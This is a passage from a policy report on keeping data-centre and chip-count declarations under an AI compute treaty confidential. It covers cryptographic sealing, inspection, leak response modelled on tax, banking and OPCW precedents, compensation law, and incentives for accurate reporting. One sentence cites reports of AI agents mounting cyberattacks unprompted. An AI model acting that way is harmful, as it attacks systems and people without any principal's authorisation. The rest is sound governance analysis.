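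A chip count needs extra protection because it is easy to guess. If an operator hashes only the words "Site 14: 57,000 chips", a competitor who knows the format can hash the same words with every number up to a million and see which result matches. An ordinary computer can do that in about a second. Adding the chip model and the address hardly helps. With 20 possible models and 1,000 possible addresses, a modern graphics processor can try all 20 billion combinations in under a minute.

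Philippe and colleagues therefore put a long random number into each record before hashing it. If the number has 256 bits, the competitor would have to try up to 2²⁵⁶ random numbers for every possible chip count, which no computer can do. Each site needs its own random number. If an operator used one number for all its sites, opening the first record would reveal that number, and readers could then guess the other counts.

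The inspecting side supplies a second random number, which also goes into the record. This one proves the date, because the state could not have prepared the hash before receiving the number.

The state must keep its random numbers safe, because it can't open a record if it has lost the number for it. A state with something to hide might claim to have lost one, so a treaty should treat a failure to open a record as a failure to declare the site. The authority should also store the random numbers and the hashes on separate systems, since a thief who had both could guess the chip counts as easily as if there were no random numbers.

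### Opening one site at a time

If a state hashed its whole declaration as one document, it would have to reveal everything to prove anything. Philippe and colleagues avoid this with a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree. For a country with four sites it works like this:

1. The authority hashes each site's record, including its random number, to get H1, H2, H3 and H4.
2. It hashes H1 and H2 together to get H12, and H3 and H4 together to get H34.
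3. It hashes H12 and H34 together to get the top hash, and sends only this to the treaty body.

To open Site 3, the authority sends the site's record, its random number, H4 and H12. The inspector hashes the record to get H3, combines it with H4 to get H34, and combines that with H12. The result must equal the top hash the treaty body already holds. If anyone had changed the record by a single chip, the two would differ. The inspector learns nothing about the contents of the other three records.

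The tree can also help inspectors look for undeclared sites. Philippe and colleagues cover the map of North Korea with a grid of 151,200 points, roughly a mile apart, and give each point its own place in the tree. They expect only 100 to 200 sites, so the sealed record for nearly every point would be "nothing". If the United States suspected activity at some location, it could ask North Korea to open the record for that point. A record of a site would show that North Korea had declared it, and inspectors could visit later. A record of "nothing" would lead to a special inspection.

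The same method could cover much larger countries. A rectangle around the mainland United States would need about five million points, and the proof for one point would contain 23 hashes, less than a kilobyte. Crowding would be a bigger problem than size, since one square mile of northern Virginia can hold data centres belonging to several companies. Each would need a separate branch of the tree, so that opening one record did not expose its neighbours. Empty points would need random numbers too, because otherwise an inspector who opened one record could recognise the hash of "nothing" beside it.

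A record can have several layers, each sealed separately. For a data centre, the outer layer could give the operator, address and power, the next layer could give the chip models and counts, and the innermost could list the tenants and large training runs. Inspectors who wanted to confirm that a building was on the list would open only the outer layer.

States would have to update their declarations often, because chips move. Philippe and colleagues propose that each state sign every new commitment and include a hash of the previous one, so that the state cannot later replace part of the history. This would make corrections like Mozambique's easier to judge, because the treaty body could open the old and new records for a few sites and ask why they differed.

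Opening a record still sends firm-level data abroad, so the state needs legal authority to do it. The model transfer clause requires the treaty body to explain each request for further entries, so it would need a small change to accept random selection as a sufficient reason. The ten days' notice to the company would do less harm here, because the company could no longer change the sealed figure, although it could still move chips.

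Companies could also seal their most sensitive records themselves and give the national authority only the hashes. Tax officials and people making freedom-of-information requests would then find nothing readable in the government's files. The authority could not check the records either, so this method suits tenant lists better than chip counts, which the authority has to compare with electricity bills.

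### Checking that a sealed record is true

A seal proves only that a record has not changed. A state can seal a false count as easily as a true one, so inspectors still have to open records and count chips. The number of records they need to open depends on how many are false. If 10 of 100 sealed records are false and inspectors check 20 at random, they have about a 90% chance of choosing at least one false record. If only one is false, the chance falls to 20%. A single hidden cluster could be enough for a forbidden training run, so random checks would need support from other evidence.

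The state should not choose which records to open, because it would start with the accurate ones. Philippe and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea might prefer to choose the order, beginning with sites that others already know about, but say that random selection would give the United States more confidence. UNIDIR (2025), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes a version in which a state shows that some of its missile silos are empty. A public random number generator selects the silos, so neither side can influence the choice, and satellites then photograph them. The selection method would work equally well for data centres, but satellite photographs could not verify the records because they cannot show how many chips are inside a building.

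A state could also prove some facts without opening any records. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) combines such proofs with commitments to show that a state is keeping to warhead limits without revealing the details. In the five-operator example, the authority could prove that the sealed counts add up to 1,000,000 without showing any of them. The treaty body would then know that the national total matched the sealed records. It would not know whether the records matched what was in the buildings, or whether a sixth operator had been left out.

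The security of these seals depends on the hash function. Researchers have broken older ones, including SHA-1, for which they produced two different PDF files with the same hash. A state that could do this with its declaration could prepare an honest version and a false one, then later reveal whichever suited it. Philippe and colleagues point out that experts had expected the SHA-1 result for years, so states would probably have time to reseal their records with a newer function. They also suggest that each side choose a function it trusts and that the two be combined, so that the seal stays secure as long as either function does.

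### Which entries to seal

If a treaty body can keep secrets, sending it the basic declaration openly is better for verification. Its staff can look for odd patterns across all the sites at once, whereas they can examine sealed records only one at a time. Sealing is more useful between rivals, or in the early years of a treaty, when the alternative may be no declaration at all. A cautious state could divide the registry entries like this:

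| Entry | What the state sends at first | What inspectors can see later |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, owner and address, sites above 10 megawatts | The entry itself | The site |
| Operator, owner and address, smaller sites | A code and a sealed record | The opened record, if they select the site |
| Chip models and counts | The national total and a sealed record for each site | The opened record, then the chips |
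| Power capacity | A rounded figure for large sites, a sealed record for small ones | The exact figure |
| Network layout and tenants | A hash of each document, with a random number | The documents, at the site |
| Large training runs | A sealed record of each run | The opened record, or only the result of a check |

Sealing the link between codes and addresses stops a state from sending inspectors to the wrong building. Hashes of documents kept at the site stop an operator from rewriting the documents undetected before a visit. The operator could also seal its serial-number lists on the same date to help catch chips that appear at two sites. A computer that both sides trusted could then compare the lists and report only the duplicates.

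### What AI verification research adds

A sealed chip count does not show what the chips have been doing. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check this. The first uses security features built into the chips to record their activity. Two more would attach equipment to existing hardware, one using network taps to intercept data passing between chips and the other using sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the work of national intelligence agencies.

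Inspectors could use power meters together with a sealed record of a training run. They would estimate how much computing the site had done from the meter readings. A small cluster of chips that both sides had physically secured would then repeat parts of the declared work, to check that it gave the declared results and that all the declared work added up to the estimated total. The developer's code and data would stay inside the cluster. If the estimate were much higher than the declared total, inspectors would have good reason to open more records.

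Much of this equipment was still unbuilt or untested when Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025. Researchers had yet to find reliable ways to detect code and data designed to fool the repeated calculation, or to predict how efficiently a cluster should run a given job. If those predictions are poor, a developer could hide a forbidden run by claiming that its chips had worked inefficiently. Engineers also needed to find or develop suitable network taps, sensors and tamper-proof enclosures. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the technical checks until this work makes substantial progress.

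Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, and sealed records would make them more useful. If an employee reported that Site 14 held 70,000 chips, inspectors would know which record to open, and the state could not secretly change that record first.

Sealing needs only ordinary software, but Philippe and colleagues present a design with worked examples and do not test it on a state's real sites. A trial would need to measure how often honest operators make mistakes, because a typing error in a sealed record looks like a lie when inspectors open it. A treaty could let operators submit signed corrections until the day inspectors choose which sites to visit. It could also require the original records to be kept, so that inspectors can see which operators make corrections unusually often.

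## Responding to leaks: suspension, investigation and compensation

Classification levels and sealed records make leaks less likely, but a chip count can't be made secret again once a competitor has read it. A state can demand proof of good security before it sends any data, and stop sending it if the recipient proves careless. The treaty body can investigate and discipline its own staff. A company whose secret has leaked will mainly want compensation, which it will usually have to get from its own government.

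### Security checks before the first transfer

Tax authorities in more than 100 jurisdictions exchange data every year on bank accounts held by foreign residents, under the Common Reporting Standard. The Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes, hosted by the OECD, assesses which jurisdictions are fit to receive the data. Under the OECD's *Terms of Reference for the Confidentiality and Data Safeguards Assessment*, a jurisdiction counts as an "Appropriate Partner" only if it keeps the information confidential and secure, and uses it as the exchange agreement allows.

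Assessors, whom the OECD describes as legal, operational and cybersecurity experts, examine a jurisdiction's secrecy laws, how its tax office manages security, and whether it can detect and punish breaches. The *Confidentiality and Information Security Management Toolkit* (2024) covers investigating breaches, imposing sanctions, notifying the foreign authorities whose data leaked, and reviewing security afterwards. The assessors make one assessment before exchanges begin and another after, when they can see how the systems work in practice. Some jurisdictions have had to carry out an action plan before they could receive any data.

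These checks can take years. Assessors began Ukraine's in 2019 and finished the last stage in December 2023, though the war probably caused some of the delay. The State Tax Service received the approved report on 26 June 2024, and the exchange agreement took effect for Ukraine two days later.

With a shared assessment, each sender does not have to examine every recipient itself. The FDA's commissioner, by contrast, must examine each recipient before sharing trade secrets. In a compute treaty, the assessment should also cover the treaty body, because that body would hold more firm-level data than any member.

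### The theft of Bulgaria's tax records

On 15 July 2019, somebody gave Bulgarian media a large amount of data stolen from the National Revenue Agency. Tax Notes, a trade publication, reported that the hackers had reached 3% of the agency's databases and that the leak affected about 4 million living Bulgarians and 1.1 million who had died. The leak included account data that other countries had sent, making it the first known breach of data exchanged under the Common Reporting Standard. The thieves took this data from the agency itself, not from the network that carries data between tax authorities.

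According to the OECD's *Statement on the data breach in the National Revenue Agency of Bulgaria* (2019), the Global Forum suspended exchanges as soon as it learned of the theft and sent data security experts to Bulgaria. Other jurisdictions did not have to send data there until the experts were satisfied. Belgium immediately stopped all automatic exchange, and Germany suspended exchanges of income tax and value-added tax information.

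Switzerland took longer because its law required a formal decision by the Federal Council, the country's cabinet. The State Secretariat for International Finance's *Switzerland suspends AEOI with Bulgaria* (2019) announced that decision on 20 September, more than two months after the theft but just before the next annual transfer at the end of the month. Chip declarations would be more frequent, so a two-month wait could mean sending new chip counts to an office that had already been breached. The national authority should be able to pause transfers itself and ask ministers to confirm the decision afterwards.

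Governments also differed in how they told the victims. New Zealand's tax office wrote to each person affected and informed the banks, according to Inland Revenue's *Bulgarian data breach information*. The data it had sent contained names, addresses, birth dates and tax numbers, but no financial details, which limited the damage. The Digital Freedom Fund's *Accountability for Bulgaria's Personal Data Leak* reports that people did not know which of their data had leaked. Bulgaria's tax agency eventually offered an online tool, but it only showed people whether they were among the victims. An operator whose wiring plan has leaked needs to know which version leaked so that it can change the connections. Its own national authority should give this information to the operator and any tenants named in the file.

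Bulgaria could still have duties to its partners while they withheld data from it. Large multinational groups file reports that break down their revenue, profit and tax by country, and governments exchange these too. The OECD's *Country-by-Country Reporting* (2020) records that in August 2019 Bulgaria registered as a country that sends such reports but does not receive them. The review doesn't give the theft as the reason, though the timing suggests it. Under a compute treaty, a state that leaked other states' data could likewise have to keep declaring its own data centres but receive nothing about anyone else's.

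Bulgaria regained its partners' trust. In a 2022 OECD review, they raised no concerns about how it received data. In November 2024 its finance minister opened a Global Forum discussion on confidentiality, where she supported a further round of security assessments, according to the Bulgarian Ministry of Finance's *Deputy Prime Minister and Minister of Finance Lyudmila Petkova Signs Documents* (2024).

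The Bulgarian case is stronger evidence for suspending data transfers after a leak than for assessing security beforehand. Every jurisdiction must meet the security standard before it receives data, so Bulgaria had presumably passed its assessment not long before thieves got in. John Harrington, a tax lawyer quoted by Tax Notes, argued that better protection would reduce leaks but not eliminate them, and asked whether governments were collecting too much. The law firm Mishcon de Reya made a similar objection in *Renewed security concerns relating to OECD bulk collection of data (CRS/BO)* (2026), citing a serious attack on the French tax system and reports of AI agents mounting attacks unprompted. Both arguments support sending a treaty body fewer fields of registry data.

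### Suspending transfers without suspending verification

Bulgaria loses some revenue when tax authorities stop sending it data, but if a state stops sending chip declarations to a treaty body, the other members can no longer check that state. A government that wanted to hide a training run could exaggerate a minor leak, or arrange one, and then withhold its declarations until the inquiry ended.

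The treaty should therefore specify what a state must still do during a suspension. The state could keep delivering hashes of its records and let inspectors read the records at the data centre. It would also still send national totals if these did not identify a company. The suspension should cover only the recipient and the data fields involved in the leak. If one member's foreign ministry leaked a list of addresses, other members could stop sharing addresses with that ministry but continue to send them to the treaty body.

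A time limit on suspensions would also help. After 60 days, for example, the state would have to resume full declarations unless independent experts confirmed that the weakness remained. The tax system has no such limit, but its members have less reason to want a suspension to last.

### The hub for data on the largest banks

Another way to prepare for leaks is to give very few people access to the data. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators found that they did not know how much the world's largest banks owed one another. In 2013 they opened the International Data Hub at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, which central banks own. The hub holds data on about thirty banks, including their largest exposures to other institutions and their main sources of funding. This data would be at least as useful to a bank's competitors as a list of a developer's chips would be to the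 developer's competitors.

The banks report to their home supervisors, who pass the data to the hub. A multilateral agreement limits what the hub may do with it. Staff prepare reports for the participating central banks and supervisors. These authorities govern the hub and decide together who else may receive anything. The public gets no figures for individual banks.

This is much narrower than the OPCW's system, which circulates declarations to every state party. It also gives each recipient a reason to be careful, because a supervisor that leaked another country's data would put its own banks' data at risk. AI chips are concentrated in a similarly small number of companies, so a compute treaty could share firm-level data only with the states that host large clusters.

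However, bank supervisors mostly share the aim of seeing a crisis coming, while the states that qualified for access to registry data would be those with the largest clusters, which would be each other's main rivals. States without clusters would get no data, although they would have as much interest as anyone in knowing whether the treaty's limits held. The hub is a good model for controlling access among the treaty body's staff but a poor one for deciding which governments see the data.

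### How the OPCW investigates a leak

Suppose a compute treaty body had copied the OPCW's rules, and one of its inspectors passed the wiring plan of the imaginary 100-megawatt data centre to a rival developer. The operator would have to persuade its government to make an allegation, because it could not make one itself. The Director-General would then have to investigate. The Director-General would also have to start an investigation without an allegation if there were sufficient indication that somebody had broken the rules.

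The OPCW policy defines a breach broadly. Any unauthorised disclosure counts, whatever the person intended and whether or not it did harm. Staff can also violate their duties without any disclosure, if they ignore the handling rules and so create a clear risk of one. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. The Director-General reviews the allegation. If the evidence is too thin, the case can end there.
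2. If the evidence would be enough to suggest a violation, the Director-General can interview staff, consult companies that a state has nominated, and ask states how they handled their copies. The suspected employee may lose access to files, or pay, in the meantime.
3. After three months, the people entitled to the final report, other than the suspects, get a progress report if the inquiry is still open.
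4. The Director-General writes a full report for those directly involved and an edited one that any state party can request. Both should propose ways to prevent a repetition where possible.

A current OPCW inspector faces discipline under the staff rules. A former inspector faces only a written censure, a ban on working for the OPCW again, and the loss of financial entitlements such as those in its savings fund. These penalties would matter little to someone who had sold a wiring plan for millions of dollars.

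An inspector can be imprisoned only if the Director-General waives their immunity from prosecution. The policy reserves waivers for serious breaches in which the investigation has established who was responsible and the leak has caused damage. The inspector can appeal, and a state must then bring the case. In the United States, the confidentiality section of the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* sets a penalty of up to five years in prison for American officials and also applies to OPCW staff. If the inspector lives in a country outside the Convention, the Director-General can do little more than encourage its government to act.

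If a government rejects the Director-General's findings, or the investigation finds that a state party was the source, the dispute can go to the Confidentiality Commission. The states parties appoint its 20 members for two-year terms, four from each of the OPCW's five regions. Members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. The OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025) lists the current members, who include nationals of China, Russia, Iran and the United Kingdom but no American.

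The Commission first tries to mediate. If that fails, it writes a report with non-binding recommendations. It can make a binding decision only between two states that have both agreed to accept one, so it cannot order the OPCW itself to do anything. A company cannot bring a case. There is no public record of the Commission settling a dispute, which may mean that states have had few serious complaints or that they do not expect much from it.

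The Convention's Confidentiality Annex also states that the OPCW is not liable for breaches of confidentiality by its staff. The policy leaves compensation to the states parties. One reason is that members fund the OPCW, so a large award to one American company would come partly from the governments of its competitors. But this means that the organisation that chooses and supervises the inspectors pays none of the compensation when one of them leaks.

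### Two tests in The Hague

On 13 April 2018, Dutch military intelligence caught four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, beside the OPCW's headquarters. They had parked a hired car at the hotel next door, with an antenna and other equipment in the boot for breaking into the organisation's wireless network. The OPCW was then working on the nerve-agent poisoning of Sergei Skripal in Salisbury and a suspected chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma. The Dutch expelled the men, who carried diplomatic passports, and made the case public in October, on the same day that American prosecutors charged them.

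Russia denied the accusation and described the visit as routine. That account is hard to reconcile with what the Dutch found on the men, including a taxi receipt for a ride from a street beside a GRU building to a Moscow airport.

The attempt to spy on the OPCW failed because the host country's intelligence service was watching. The OPCW's breach procedure played no part in stopping it, since that procedure works best against people who have signed a secrecy agreement. If the Russian spies had succeeded, the Director-General could have raised the matter with the Executive Council, where Russia had a seat. A compute treaty body would be at least as attractive a target. It should have its headquarters in a country with capable counter-intelligence and keep chip counts on computers that nobody can access from outside the building.

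The second test came from inside the OPCW. In March 2019 a fact-finding team reported reasonable grounds to believe that somebody had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon in Douma in April 2018. Two months later an internal engineering assessment appeared online. It argued that two gas cylinders found at the scene had more likely been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft, which would suggest that someone had staged the attack. More internal documents and emails followed.

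The OPCW's Director-General, Fernando Arias, ordered an inquiry and announced its results in February 2020. The investigators found that two former inspectors, whom they called A and B, had violated their duty to protect confidential information. Arias said they were not whistle-blowers but people who could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. According to the OPCW, Inspector A had not belonged to the fact-finding team, and Inspector B had left the organisation before the team did most of its analysis.

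Inspector A, Ian Henderson, told a meeting of Security Council members in January 2020 that the final report contradicted what team members had understood after visiting Douma. José Bustani, the OPCW's first Director-General, was among those who accused the organisation's managers of suppressing dissent. The critics also objected that the inquiry investigated who had breached confidentiality but not whether managers had mishandled the evidence.

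That last objection has force even if the inspectors were wrong about the cylinders. In 2023 a separate OPCW team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped them. That finding resolves much of the technical dispute, but not whether an organisation should investigate a leak that accuses its own managers. Under the OPCW policy, the Director-General personally directs every investigation, with no exception for leaks of this kind.

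A compute treaty could give those cases to an outside panel cleared to read the files. Inspectors should also be able to take a technical disagreement to that panel without breaking their secrecy agreements. Otherwise, an inspector who believed that managers had ignored evidence of a forbidden training run could alert other states only by leaking a developer's secrets.

### Monsanto and the government's promise

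If the treaty body does not pay, an American company can try to sue its own government. The Fifth Amendment to the Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the Supreme Court decided that such property can include trade secrets.

Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data on its pesticides in order to sell them. It had spent more than $23 million producing the data. A 1978 law let the agency publish much of this material and use it when judging competitors' applications. The Court held that the company's rights depended on what the government had promised when it received each document:

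| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Could disclosure or use be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No clear promise of secrecy | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | Secrecy for data the company had marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| From October 1978 | Limited secrecy, with the exceptions set out in advance | No, if officials kept to the law |

Even for the middle period, Monsanto could not stop the government. It could only claim compensation afterwards.

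A registry law that openly provides for transfers to a treaty body would put companies in the position described in the last row of the table, so the transfer itself would probably not be a taking. If the law also promised to keep the data secret from everyone else, companies would have a basis for a claim if officials later broke that promise. An operator could also argue that Monsanto accepted the agency's conditions in exchange for permission to sell pesticides, while it gets nothing comparable for reporting its chips. The Supreme Court accepted a similar distinction in Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015), when it held that permission to sell raisins was not a special benefit for which growers had to give up part of their crop.

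The larger problem is that Monsanto concerned a deliberate act under a statute. A takings claim normally requires an act the government authorised, but an official who sells a chip count is breaking the law. The case for compensation is even weaker if the seller works for a treaty body.

European law has produced a better result for individuals. A victim of the Bulgarian theft sued the tax agency, and in December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that fear of future misuse can count as damage and that the agency had to prove its security was adequate. But the ruling interprets the EU's data protection law, which protects people, not companies.

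### What the chemical weapons statute adds

Congress dealt with the gap for chemical companies in section 6713 of the same title of the U.S. Code. Actions by OPCW officials under the Convention count as actions of the United States for a public purpose, so a company can bring a takings claim in the Court of Federal Claims over a foreign inspector's actions. It can also sue in a district court for torts (civil wrongs such as negligence) by OPCW or American officials. The government may not plead sovereign immunity, its usual protection from lawsuits.

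To bring a takings claim, the company must give a year's notice, during which the government seeks redress through diplomacy and other means. The company must then present enough evidence that an OPCW official or inspector caused the loss of its information. If it does, the government has to disprove the claim. This shift in the burden of proof matters because the company cannot search the OPCW's files in The Hague.

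The court must consider the information's value and significance, whether others could already obtain it, how far it rests on patents or trade secrets, and whether similar technology has since emerged elsewhere. These factors would count against the operator of the imaginary data centre if the leak revealed only its count of 57,000 chips, because outsiders could already estimate that number. They would be more favourable if the leak revealed an unusual network layout. The claim covers "proprietary information of the plaintiff", so tenants could sue over their own secrets even if the operator had filed the report.

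After it has paid, the government is supposed to recover the money from those responsible. The statute also reaches people who benefited:

| Who | What they face |
|---|---|
| The OPCW official or other foreign person whose act made the United States liable | Sanctions for at least ten years, including frozen assets |
| A foreign company that knowingly helped or encouraged the leak | The same sanctions |
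| A foreign company that acquired or used the information | A lawsuit by the American company, if the leak came from an inspector or an American official |
| A foreign government that knowingly helped or encouraged the leak | Sanctions for at least five years, unless the President waives them for national security |
| A foreign government that directed an inspector of its own nationality and refuses to reimburse the United States | A lawsuit by the Attorney General |

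The United States can suspend the sanctions if the offender pays full compensation. It can also deny entry to people who trade in stolen American business information, controlling shareholders of companies involved in a leak, and the spouses and minor children of either group.

These threats would probably deter an inspector or a mid-sized chemical company more than a major power. The sanctions on governments include ending arms sales and economic aid, but China receives neither from the United States. Refusing landing rights to a country's state-owned airlines would hurt, but a President might well waive that sanction to avoid a wider dispute over a leak of one company's wiring plan. A judgment against a foreign developer is worth little if the developer has no assets in the United States.

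Section 6713 is also weak for a system in which many governments hold the data, because it covers OPCW and American officials but not a clerk in another state party's foreign ministry. Its rule on evidence is narrower still, covering only leaks by OPCW officials and inspectors. Read literally, the rule gives a company no way to prove a takings claim over a leak by the Department of Commerce, although the statute allows the company to bring one.

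A company may not know where its data leaked. If a chip count passes through a national authority, a treaty body and several governments before it appears online, each can blame the others. A compute statute should therefore require the company's own government to compensate it once the company shows that the leaked data match what it reported and that it did not publish them itself. Unlike the company, that government can demand access logs from the treaty body and question other states. The statute could also shorten the one-year notice period, since a leaked training schedule would lose most of its value to competitors within a year.

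Operators will find it hard to prove how much they lost from a leak of ordinary registry entries. A fixed payment for a leaked chip count or address, with the option to prove a larger loss, would spare small operators the expense of arguing about what a competitor had gained. States could share the cost through the treaty. If the treaty body's staff caused the leak, the body would use a fund financed by all members to reimburse the government that paid the operator. Members would then have a financial reason to ask about the body's security before a leak occurred.

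## Whether trust in confidentiality makes firms report accurately

Secrecy laws, security checks and compensation protect companies, but governments hope these measures will also improve the data, because an operator that trusts the registry should have less reason to hide its chips. The evidence for this is mixed. Promises of confidentiality slightly increase responses to surveys on sensitive subjects, and some companies have adjusted their accounts to keep tax figures from being published. But secrecy also means that fewer people see the figures and might notice a false one. The available studies concern surveys, taxes and aviation rather than AI data centres.

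### Refusing, delaying and falsifying

A company that distrusts the registry can refuse to report, file late or with blank fields, or file a false figure. If the owner of a known 100-megawatt site files nothing, the national authority will notice as soon as the deadline passes. It will also notice a late report, but a forbidden training run may be over by the time the report arrives. A false report is much harder to spot. If the operator declares 45,000 chips instead of 57,000, inspectors will miss the other 12,000 unless they count the chips or compare the figure with other records.

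Evidence that confidentiality leads more firms to report does not show that their reports are accurate. The EU's data centre database keeps every site's figures confidential, yet some reports are missing and others are unreliable. Some of these failures probably had nothing to do with trust, because operators can overlook a new reporting duty or misread a meter.

The claim to test is therefore that operators that know the correct figure, and know they must report it, are less likely to withhold or change it if they believe that only the authorised recipients will see it.

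### A simple model of the operator's choice

An operator that cares only about money would tell the truth if:

chance of a leak × loss from a leak < chance of detection × fine

An honest report is cheaper for an operator than a false one if the chance of a leak times the loss it would cause is less than the chance of detection times the fine. Suppose a leak would cost the operator $200 million, the fine for a false report is $20 million, and the authority detects 30% of false reports. A false report then costs $6 million on average, so an honest one is cheaper only if the chance of a leak is below 3%. That limit would rise to 6% if inspectors detected 60% of false reports or if the fine doubled.

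The table shows the highest leak risk at which honesty still pays, with the fine kept at $20 million:

| Chance of detection | Leak would cost $200 million | Leak would cost $50 million | Leak would cost $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.5% | 6% | 30% |
| 30% | 3% | 12% | 60% |
| 60% | 6% | 24% | Honesty always pays |

Confidentiality might hardly affect whether a firm accurately reports a chip count that competitors could already estimate. It could matter more for a novel network layout or a training schedule. If the model is roughly right, better confidentiality should improve the accuracy of only a few registry entries.

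In the model, lying should also carry a higher fine than refusing. The authority is almost certain to detect a refusal at a known site, so with a $20 million fine for either offence, refusing costs $20 million and lying costs $6 million on average. An operator that distrusted the registry would lie. If the fine for a false report were $100 million, lying would cost $30 million on average and the operator would refuse instead. That is better for the treaty, because the authority would know which figure was missing.

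The biggest omission is any gain from the lie itself. An operator hiding a forbidden training run wants to keep the run going as well as avoid a leak. If the run is worth more than $6 million to it, lying pays in the first example even if the registry never leaks. Confidentiality can reassure companies that have only commercial secrets to protect, but it can't make an operator report a forbidden run that it wants to continue.

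The model leaves out other things too:

- Operators act on what they believe about leaks, which may be far from the real risk.
- They may fear their own government more than a hacker, as taxpayers had reason to after the US tax agency shared addresses with immigration officers in 2025.
- Managers may refuse to sign a false form because they could go to prison, or because they think it is wrong.
- Both risks build up over time. With a 1% chance of a leak each quarter, the chance of at least one leak in three years is about 11%, so the chance of detection has to cover the same three years.
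- The government may want the false figure itself, and may not look for it.

### Promises of confidentiality in surveys

Survey researchers have run the most direct tests of confidentiality promises, by randomly assigning different promises to different people. Singer, Von Thurn and Miller (1995) combined the results of these experiments in *Confidentiality Assurances and Response* and found no evidence that stronger promises generally improve response. Promises did have a small but statistically significant benefit when the questions were about sensitive matters.

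*Methods to increase response to postal and electronic questionnaires*, a review of trials, describes a single trial of 25,000 people in which an assurance of confidentiality raised the odds of a reply by a third. That increase would raise a 30% response rate to about 36%.

Elaborate promises of confidentiality can discourage people from responding. Mayer (2002), in *Privacy and Confidentiality Research and the U.S. Census Bureau*, describes experiments from 1992 in which people were less willing to take part in a harmless survey after reading a more detailed assurance. They seem to have inferred that the questions would be embarrassing. In tests of census forms, more people returned the form when told that the law required a response, while a stronger assurance of confidentiality did no better than the standard one. A registry form should therefore briefly state the legal duty to respond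 and the limits on access to the data.

Couper, Singer and colleagues (2010), in *Experimental Studies of Disclosure Risk, Disclosure Harm, Topic Sensitivity, and Survey Participation*, came close to testing the left side of the model. They sent questionnaires to a national sample of 8,000 Americans, with 20 versions of the covering letter. Every letter said the answers were confidential. Some added that there was a one in ten, or one in a million, chance that someone would connect the person's name with the answers. Some also listed what might happen then, such as a partner learning of an affair. The share of people who returned the form was:

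| Stated chance of a leak | Letter described possible harm | Letter did not describe harm |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten | 24.0% | 31.9% |
| One in a million | 28.7% | 29.9% |
| None stated | – | 28.6% |

Describing the harm from a leak significantly reduced the return rate, but the stated chance of a leak had no significant effect overall. The model assumes that people multiply the harm by the chance. Consistent with this, people in the left-hand column, who had read about the harm, returned fewer forms when the risk was high. But in the right-hand column, the return rate was slightly higher at the higher risk, which the model does not predict. The questionnaire's topic had a larger effect than either the harm or the risk, with 18.2% of people returning one about money and 41.0% returning one about leisure.

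Little of this applies to a data centre operator. Most of these experiments measured whether private individuals returned a voluntary form, which is weak evidence of whether a company's answers are true. Among the people who replied to Couper and colleagues, the wording about risk and harm did not affect how many questions they left blank. An AI company also has lawyers who will think of the harm without being told. But its managers may be no better than householders at telling a 1% risk from a 3% risk, so a well-publicised leak would probably affect them more than a security certificate would.

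Average effects can also hide rare but serious failures. Mayer notes that some countries have had to postpone a census because of public concern about privacy. A few large operators could agree to refuse much more easily than a whole population, and a boycott by two or three of them would leave a registry with very little data.

### Companies that faced public tax disclosure

Several governments have published figures from company tax returns that used to be secret. In the model's terms, publication raises the chance of a leak to 100%. If fear of exposure makes companies distort their reports, the distortion should appear in these cases.

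Japan used to publish information about taxpayers above a threshold. *The Effect of Public Disclosure on Reported Taxable Income* (Hasegawa, Hoopes and colleagues, 2013) found that a non-trivial number of individuals and companies close to the threshold under-reported to stay off the list. It found no evidence that companies' taxable income fell after publication ended, which should have happened if publication had been keeping taxpayers honest, as its supporters had expected.

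A similar Australian law, passed in June 2013, required the tax office to publish the total income, taxable income and tax payable of every company with a total income of at least 100 million Australian dollars. In *Public Tax-Return Disclosure*, Hoopes, Robinson and Slemrod (2018) used grouped figures from the tax office to count the companies that reported total income between 95 and 100 million dollars. In the first year the law covered, their number rose by 33% among publicly listed companies, 65% among Australian-owned private companies and 73% among foreign-owned ones.

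The increases for the two unlisted groups are much larger than normal year-to-year variation, but the increase for listed companies is not. The study is therefore weak evidence that listed companies avoided disclosure. The difference makes sense, because listed companies already publish accounts and had less left to hide.

Some of the avoidance may have been legal. The threshold applied to each company, not to the whole group, so an owner could stay below it by dividing a business between several companies. A registry that counted each company's chips separately would encourage owners to do the same. An owner of 40 H100s could put them in three subsidiaries and stay below the limit of 16 in MIRI's draft treaty. The law should therefore count all chips under common control together.

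Operators with hundreds of thousands of chips are too far above any plausible threshold to use this trick, so the Japanese and Australian results apply mainly to small holders. Those results also come from cases where the government was certain to publish the data, and a small risk of a leak ought to have a weaker effect.

Share prices give some idea of what publication costs larger companies. *How do investors value the publication of tax information* (2024) examined a European rule that made multinationals publish country-by-country figures they had already given to tax authorities in confidence. Share prices fell significantly in response. Because the authorities already had the data, the fall reflects only what investors expected publication to cost.

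Disclosure can harm companies by provoking a political reaction as well as by helping competitors. In Australia, share prices fell for companies that were revealed to have paid no tax, and Hoopes and colleagues concluded that investors mainly feared a political reaction. The government later announced a new tax on profits that companies had diverted abroad. AI companies might likewise worry that published chip counts would lead to new taxes or limits on electricity use. A secrecy clause that kept out competitors but let every ministry use the data would not address that fear.

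Reporting confidentially to officials can change what companies do, even without public pressure. Since 2016 the EU has required multinationals with revenues above €750 million to report privately to tax authorities on where they earn their profits and where they operate. Joshi, Markle and Robinson (2026) used this threshold to measure the effect, and found that companies reduced the mismatch between where they booked profits and where they did business. These reports are the closest thing in this evidence to a compute registry, because they are compulsory, confidential and cover large companies. But the study had no comparison group with weaker confidentiality, so it does not show that companies would have reported less accurately without it.

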